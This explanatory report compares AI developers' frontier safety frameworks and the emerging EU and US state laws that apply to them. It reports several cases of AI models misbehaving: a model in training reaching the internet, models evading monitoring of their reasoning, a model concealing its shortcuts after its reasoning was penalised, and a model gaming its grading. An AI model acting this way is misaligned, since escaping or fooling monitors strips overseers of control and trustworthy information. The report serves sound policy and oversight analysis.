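OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much compute as the model uses for the monitored inference (producing output), but says the figure varies substantially between tasks. If a training run used 1,000 chips for inference, monitoring would need about 200 more. This is less than "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin described it, because training also uses chips for work that the monitors don't watch.

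The monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and tests in which a model uses tools. A regional developer with a weaker model would not need this monitoring under OpenAI's rule, but it would still need good isolation for any test of cyberattack skills.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an escape under the new system on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the work did not stop for two and a half hours, far longer than the August rule seems to allow. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October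 while it looked for the cause.

The company now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the wait after someone decides to stop a model, but it doesn't make the decision any faster.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools.

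More evidence followed over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

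Both tests started from known flaws, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's experts tested Astra more directly against that threshold by using it on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser, opening a file was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. In the operating system, an ordinary user could gain full control.

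The threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, at every level of severity and without human help. The expert results OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI gave the model the rating anyway, which was sensible because wrongly withholding it would have meant weaker safeguards on a model already this capable.

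### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI had to guard against criminals who misuse Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. The published figures compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyberattack requests that use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Goes after bait in the surrounding security systems when its assigned task is very hard | 56% | 0% |

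The refusal rate is a large improvement, but it would not be enough alone, because Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards. Separate classifiers look for misuse, OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and investigators search for abuse afterwards. The September announcement gave no success rate for these safeguards combined.

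The bait test simulated the conditions in which the Hugging Face incident began, without the safeguards applied to customers' requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% rather than 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be a similar test, and again 0% for Astra. The 0% result is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the original Astra already highly aware of when it was being evaluated.

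To address that problem, OpenAI also monitors Astra in use. Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. However, Astra's written reasoning became substantially harder to monitor, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), which draws the finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitors can still check what Astra does, but its reasoning gives less early warning. The system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests, also includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory.

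The system card is dated 3 September. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with software developers and ChatGPT's paying users to follow over the next few days. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a restricted programme named Daybreak Blue.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action, but for developers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

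### A threshold without a safeguard standard

OpenAI had described the Critical threshold for cyberattack more than a year before Astra reached it, and used nearly the same words when it rated the model. Setting the threshold in advance let outsiders check the published evidence against a definition that OpenAI had not written to suit Astra.

Version 2 doesn't define the safeguards for Critical models. It gives examples of protections only for High models, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI hadn't made that update when it announced Astra's rating, and the link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 version.

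Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the rule. It never stopped all work on Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it had by then set new safety and security requirements. Version 2 does not require the Critical standard to appear in the framework or anyone outside the company to approve it.

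On that reading, OpenAI complied, but the rule requires very little, because a company can satisfy it by building some protections and declaring that they are the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had identified this weakness. It praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not address the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

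OpenAI had a good reason not to specify every control in advance, but it could have decided how it would judge them. It learned things about its test environments from the July incident that it had evidently not understood in 2025, and a detailed list from that year might have missed them. Version 2 already says that OpenAI sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. If OpenAI had published those levels before testing, readers would have known whether 91.5% was a pass or merely the best result available. OpenAI could also have named an outside reviewer in advance.

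A developer that borrows from the framework, such as a regional company, can copy OpenAI's thresholds quickly, but it would still have to decide what evidence is enough and which protections are adequate.

OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to Mowshowitz's account of the system card. It was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, a level at which the framework specifically requires stronger security. In some tests the model evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than the first Astra had. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but that OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the trend.

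### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). It reuses much of the Preparedness Framework. It has three tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons. Astra would therefore be in Tier 3 for cyberattack.

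The legal document applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The legal document also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier, and it still has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

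The voluntary framework is stricter on development, however. The legal document forbids release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it lacks the framework's instruction to halt work on a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the legal document, with reasons, within 30 days. It makes no such promise for the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could weaken the halt rule in the rewrite without having to explain why.

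## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It has since revised the framework three times and published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was the newest on Google DeepMind's own list at the end of July, and the company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model still uses a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

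In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind added the Tracked Capability Level, which marks a model that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds, described its risk assessments in more detail, and combined machine-learning research and misalignment risks into one group. Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, had treated misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment separately, with only an exploratory approach to misalignment.

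An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but calls its new governance section thin. The criticism is fair, because the section is one paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a committee or the person who makes the final decision, both of which OpenAI's framework identifies.

### Critical Capability Levels

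The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and works out "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for each. In the Heron example, the missing skill was laboratory troubleshooting, so it would belong to the minimal set. A model that knew a great deal of virology but could not troubleshoot would fall below the level.

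The framework has five critical levels and two tracked ones. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended weight security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a real risk of significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN uplift (critical) | Help the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
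| Cyber uplift (critical) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control | None specified |
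| Research acceleration (critical) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
| Research automation (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which Google DeepMind created by adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's level 2. The company argues that this is enough for weapons risks because the attackers who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled at stealing its weights. But a more skilled thief could publish or sell the weights, giving those attackers access to them.

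Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### The manipulation threshold

Most frameworks, including Anthropic's, have no threshold for manipulation, and neither of OpenAI's documents has tiers for it. xAI is another company that tests for it, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cybersecurity.

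A model reaches Google DeepMind's level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations through its conversations with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. For example, if a political group used a chatbot during an epidemic to talk people out of effective treatment, the model would reach the level only if it changed people's behavior reliably, not just in a few cases, and the additional harm was severe compared with a world without generative AI.

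In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described its manipulation studies as the foundation for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers can measure whether volunteers change their minds after talking to a model, but they can't run a trial that ends in large-scale harm, so someone has to judge how much harm the changed beliefs would cause. Google DeepMind therefore has good reason to call its manipulation level exploratory. Including the level is still useful because even a provisional threshold gives the company a reason to keep testing.

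Google DeepMind recommends only Level 2+ security for manipulation capabilities because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other misuse, which gives society time to respond.

### Research and misalignment

Google DeepMind's framework is less specific about automated research than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because it requires progress to accelerate "substantially" without giving a multiple. Its automation level is stricter about cost than Anthropic's, which allows models to cost up to five times as much as the researchers they replace.

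Google DeepMind may use its own pace of progress as evidence for these levels. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. When assessing weapons risks, though, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities.

A model reaches the stealth level when it can discover enough about where it is running, and evade oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then periodically reviews the risk, including from risky internal uses such as letting the model build security infrastructure, and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

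It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required. This exception is hard to rely on, because much of the evidence about a model's tendencies comes from tests, which a model at this level is likely to recognise.

The company suggests monitoring a model's written reasoning as one safeguard, but training can make that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

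### From a test result to a release

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. Its "early warning evaluations" test for the abilities in the threat scenarios. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to bring out what it can do. For later versions of the same model, the company first checks whether performance has improved materially. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

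Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it, because a model might reach the level before the next assessment. Alert thresholds can be based on test scores, expert opinion and other evidence, but the framework doesn't specify any scores for them. If a model crosses one, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan.

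The plan usually involves safeguards. But if the experts conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. This could be a sensible correction to a test that was too easy or a way to avoid an inconvenient warning, and outsiders can't tell which unless Google DeepMind publishes the old and new thresholds with its reasons.

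A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a reviewable argument that its safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before release. At the research levels, high-risk uses inside Google also need an accepted safety case. A model at a misuse level can be used internally and trained further without one, although the company must still judge that its weights are adequately secured. OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models is stricter.

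### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

Recent Gemini models had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack, including Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyberattack skills but remained below the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by the governance-analysis site ConductAtlas. The company kept its safeguards in place.

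Google released Argon in stages. On 30 September 2026 it withheld the model from the public and gave access only to selected cyber defenders, through the Fairwind Program (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The defenders could use Argon without the usual guardrails, and Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

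Giving defenders a head start makes sense because they can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, but thirteen days is a short time for hospitals to install repairs. The staged release doesn't prove that Argon had reached the critical level for cyberattack, since Google DeepMind also applies safeguards to models below that level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers all the risk areas in the framework, including both tracked levels. Independent testers examined the model for CBRN, cyberattack and manipulation risks. In the CBRN assessment, Google DeepMind also considered whether Argon had recognised that it was being tested or had deliberately underperformed.

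On automated research, the company found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Models were automating parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training.

The safeguards for Argon include safety training, protections that operate while the model answers, and action against abusive accounts. Google DeepMind tested whether its safeguards against cyberattack and CBRN misuse covered the right requests and withstood jailbreaks. The report describes no similar tests of safeguards against manipulation, a gap that would matter if a later model approached the critical capability level for manipulation.

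Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported on 29 October that the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cyber defenders first. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had an entry for Argon but still none for Carbon. The company may have assessed Carbon without publishing a card, or released it without a full assessment, which the framework allows for small, low-risk releases if internal reviewers accept the risk. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every model in limited use has been through the same process as Argon.

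### The same biological threshold in three frameworks

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a threshold for a model that helps people without specialist skills or great resources to make a known biological weapon. The wording differs:

| | Google DeepMind, critical CBRN level | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Actors with low to medium resources | People with basic technical training | People with basic technical training |
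| Baseline | A world without generative AI | 2023 tools in its early assessments | Tools available in 2021 |
| Severity | Added expected harm on a "severe" scale | A weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | A known threat, in a category that starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries |

Google DeepMind refers to a model giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", meaning attacks the company has described in advance. This wording covers known weapons but is not limited to them.

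Heron's trial shows how much the baseline matters. In it, 10 of 50 volunteers succeeded with a search engine and 25 of 50 succeeded with Heron. Suppose a third group used the best chatbot of 2023 and 17 of 50 succeeded. Suppose also that each company counted uplift as meaningful if it doubled the success rate, although none of the three has published such a rule.

Heron raises the success rate from 20% without generative AI to 50%, which is 2.5 times as high. It therefore crosses the threshold under Google DeepMind's baseline. It also crosses the threshold under OpenAI's baseline, if the tools of 2021 were no more helpful than the search engine. Against the 2023 chatbot, the rate rises from 34% to 50%, only about 1.5 times as high. If Anthropic used that baseline, it would conclude that Heron had not crossed the threshold.

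Severity could also change the answer. If the weapon would kill about 300 people and gravely injure few others, the harm would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic would have to decide whether 300 deaths were catastrophic. Google DeepMind could place Heron at its tracked level, which requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

Suppose the weapon would kill 5,000 people. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which normally means the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If the laboratory step were the only obstacle, Heron would raise an attacker's chance of success by 30 percentage points. Over a decade, that adds 1,500 expected deaths (0.3 × 5,000) if there is one attempt and 15,000 if there are ten. Google DeepMind would therefore need to estimate how many groups would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure. The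 Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds depend more directly on how much the model helps each person.

Companies also differ in how they handle unclear results. After trials on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 helped enough to require stronger protections, so it released the model with them (*System card*, 2025). Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, but crossing one leads first to further study and does not automatically require the full protections.

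Google DeepMind also uses different baselines for the threshold and the release decision. Heron could reach the critical level when compared with a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider models already public. If an equally capable public model has few safeguards, the company can conclude that releasing Heron adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI in a similar situation, it doesn't have to announce that it has done so or keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

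## Laws that turn frameworks into duties, and whom they bind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks and can rewrite them, but governments have begun to limit that freedom. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a framework. Most sovereign developers fall outside these laws, because coverage depends mainly on how much computation went into training a model.

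### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns those duties into ten detailed commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

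A signatory must adopt a written framework, which its managers must approve within four weeks of the company notifying the European Commission about a covered model and at least two weeks before release. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approval.

The framework must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Heron's developer could set the first tier at double the success rate of volunteers who use only a search engine, and the second at an 80% success rate. Heron raised the rate from 20% to 50%, so it has passed the first tier but not the second.

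Because the framework must include an unreached tier, the developer has to decide in advance what a more worrying result would look like. The developer must also outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. This rule should prevent gaps like the one at OpenAI, which had no written standard for Critical safeguards when Astra reached that level. But each company chooses its own tiers, so two signatories can comply with very different ones.

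Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimate the model or their safeguards fail. If the risks are too high, they must add protections and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. Unlike the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, this rule has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

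Before release, the developer also sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could show, for example, that a model scored badly on a biology test because it refused to answer, which would mean the testers had not brought out its full ability.

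For security, signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, and must protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Many sovereign models probably qualify. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the exemption does not explicitly require developers to compare models separately for each danger.

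Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day they learn that their model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

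A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fall under the five-day deadline even though it happened during testing, because the duty covers a model's whole life.

Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed Model Reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access. They still have to test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable. METR (2025) has published a template to help with the writing. It draws mainly on the chapter, and anyone may copy it.

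### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

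The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so small companies can lose a larger share of their turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined at most 3%.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's methods with the company. It may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

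The EU has amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Those rules cover particular uses of AI and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the same 30-day commitment on changes.

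Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it. The law makes a company's promises binding but does not dictate what they are. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, though its promises are public.

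New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Act also applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, far below the European maximum.

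Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York both considered mandatory outside review but dropped it. Their final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside reviewers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An audit could matter more than a higher fine, because without an audit the state has to rely largely on the company's account of whether it followed its own framework.

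CSIS, a Washington research institute, finds that the American and European rules share a basic method, in which developers write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and reduce them. The rules differ in which harms they cover. The state laws cover catastrophes, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

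### Which models cross the lines

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, whatever the developer's revenue or location. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

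Outsiders can estimate training compute as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, reportedly has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That gives a training compute of 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If those figures are right, this is 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the Californian one. Selling or distributing Apertus in the EU would not bring it under the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designated it. With the same number of parameters, it would have reached the European threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

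Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed on 6 October 2026, is a harder case. It has a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, and the formula includes only these active parameters. Mistral gave the active number as 49 billion at the preview, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports 52 billion for the version released on 29 October.

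The number of training tokens is unknown. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral as saying "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The table therefore shows several possibilities for Large 4.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion (reported) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
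| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | At the line | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 40 trillion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

At 52 billion active parameters, the crossing point falls from 34 trillion tokens to 32 trillion. If Large 4 had been trained on as much data as Apertus, it would have used less compute, despite having 14 times as many total parameters.

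Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed at a precision common in training, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 30 days and 10²⁶ in about ten months. Two or three months of training would put Large 4 above the European threshold and well below California's. Mistral also spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning after the preview, which the simple formula leaves out. Large 4 has therefore probably crossed the European threshold, but only Mistral can confirm it.

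California's revenue test currently makes little difference to sovereign developers, because a company must also meet the compute test. Naver, for example, earns several billion dollars a year, well above the revenue threshold. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used published estimates to look for developers above 10²⁶ FLOP. As of 30 July, they found none headquartered in the twenty jurisdictions, which include South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France.

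### Mistral as a test case

Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it had not done so when METR updated its index in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, urged the company to publish a full framework. Zhu's collection in September 2026 still contained nothing from Mistral.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes, however, that Mistral has signed the Code of Practice. The public may still not see a framework, because under the Code a company gives the full document to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore satisfy the Code with a confidential framework and still be breaking its promise from Seoul.

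If Large 4 is above the European threshold and the preview counted as placing it on the market, the Code required an approved framework by 22 September, two weeks earlier. If it is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, the Code did not require a framework. Outsiders can't tell which case applies, because Mistral has not disclosed its training data and the AI Office does not have to publish what it receives.

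Mistral did disclose some safety work. Before publishing the weights, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack and test a version with reduced moderation. On release, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over prompts from three public test sets. That is the highest rate Mistral measured among open models, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Readers also can't learn from this rate how dangerous a model would have to be for Mistral to keep its weights private, which is what a framework is meant to specify.

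The question matters particularly for Large 4, which Mistral reports is among the top five models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent test of how well models find and fix security flaws. It ranks this high partly because it attempts tasks that some other models refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one of the index's tests for this reason. Mistral presents the difference as an advantage for defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is real before repairing it. But attackers need many of the same skills, and they can also download the model's weights.

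Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American argument over AI safety was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI failed to monitor, gives the charge some support. But rivals' negligence is a poor reason for Mistral not to publish its own limits, since a company confident in its safety practices could use a framework to show how they differ from those of its rivals.

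### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues looked beyond Europe and the United States to see what other governments require. They studied "middle powers", meaning places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use the models. The sample covers nineteen countries and territories, from Japan and India to Kenya and Peru, plus the EU. It includes South Korea, which has its own AI Basic Act, but not China, which has a national framework.

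Five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposals in their original form, and did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence. They recorded each provision that dealt with one of four subjects:

- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

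When a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish a missing rule from an incomplete search. Outside experts then checked the results for each place.

Sixteen of the twenty places had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses a system before they can act. Outside the EU, none of the twenty places had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

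In most of these places, a company that builds a national model has no domestic legal duty to test it for dangerous capabilities, even if the government helped pay for it.

The study is a working draft, covers nothing after 30 July 2026, and relied on AI models for much of the extraction. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. It also leaves out voluntary company commitments, such as Naver's framework and the Seoul promises. The 22% figure gives every provision equal weight, although one enforceable duty to test a model may have more effect than ten paragraphs of guidance.

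A government that supplies money or computing power to its country's own AI developers can make safety testing a condition of its support, without waiting for a new law or an international agreement. Anton Leicht argues that middle powers can't realistically constrain frontier developers abroad and should concentrate on how people use AI at home, but his argument is much weaker for a country's own developers. Schwab and colleagues wrote partly in response to him.

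### Exempting small developers, and the limits of compute

The case for exempting small developers is that the fixed costs of compliance may leave the market to the largest companies. If writing a framework, running the tests and preparing the reports cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%.

Revenue is a bad measure of size for sovereign developers. A public laboratory may earn almost nothing while its government pays for the computers, so it could train a very capable model and still count as small. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents and publish basic information about any model they train above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it doesn't require them to have a framework. The Code handles size better because it reduces paperwork for small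 companies but still requires them to test their models.

Compute is a closer proxy for capability, since more training generally produces a more capable model, but the relationship changes over time. In Anthropic's example of AI progress, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. After three years, a model with the same ability would fall below even the European threshold, although it would be no less dangerous.

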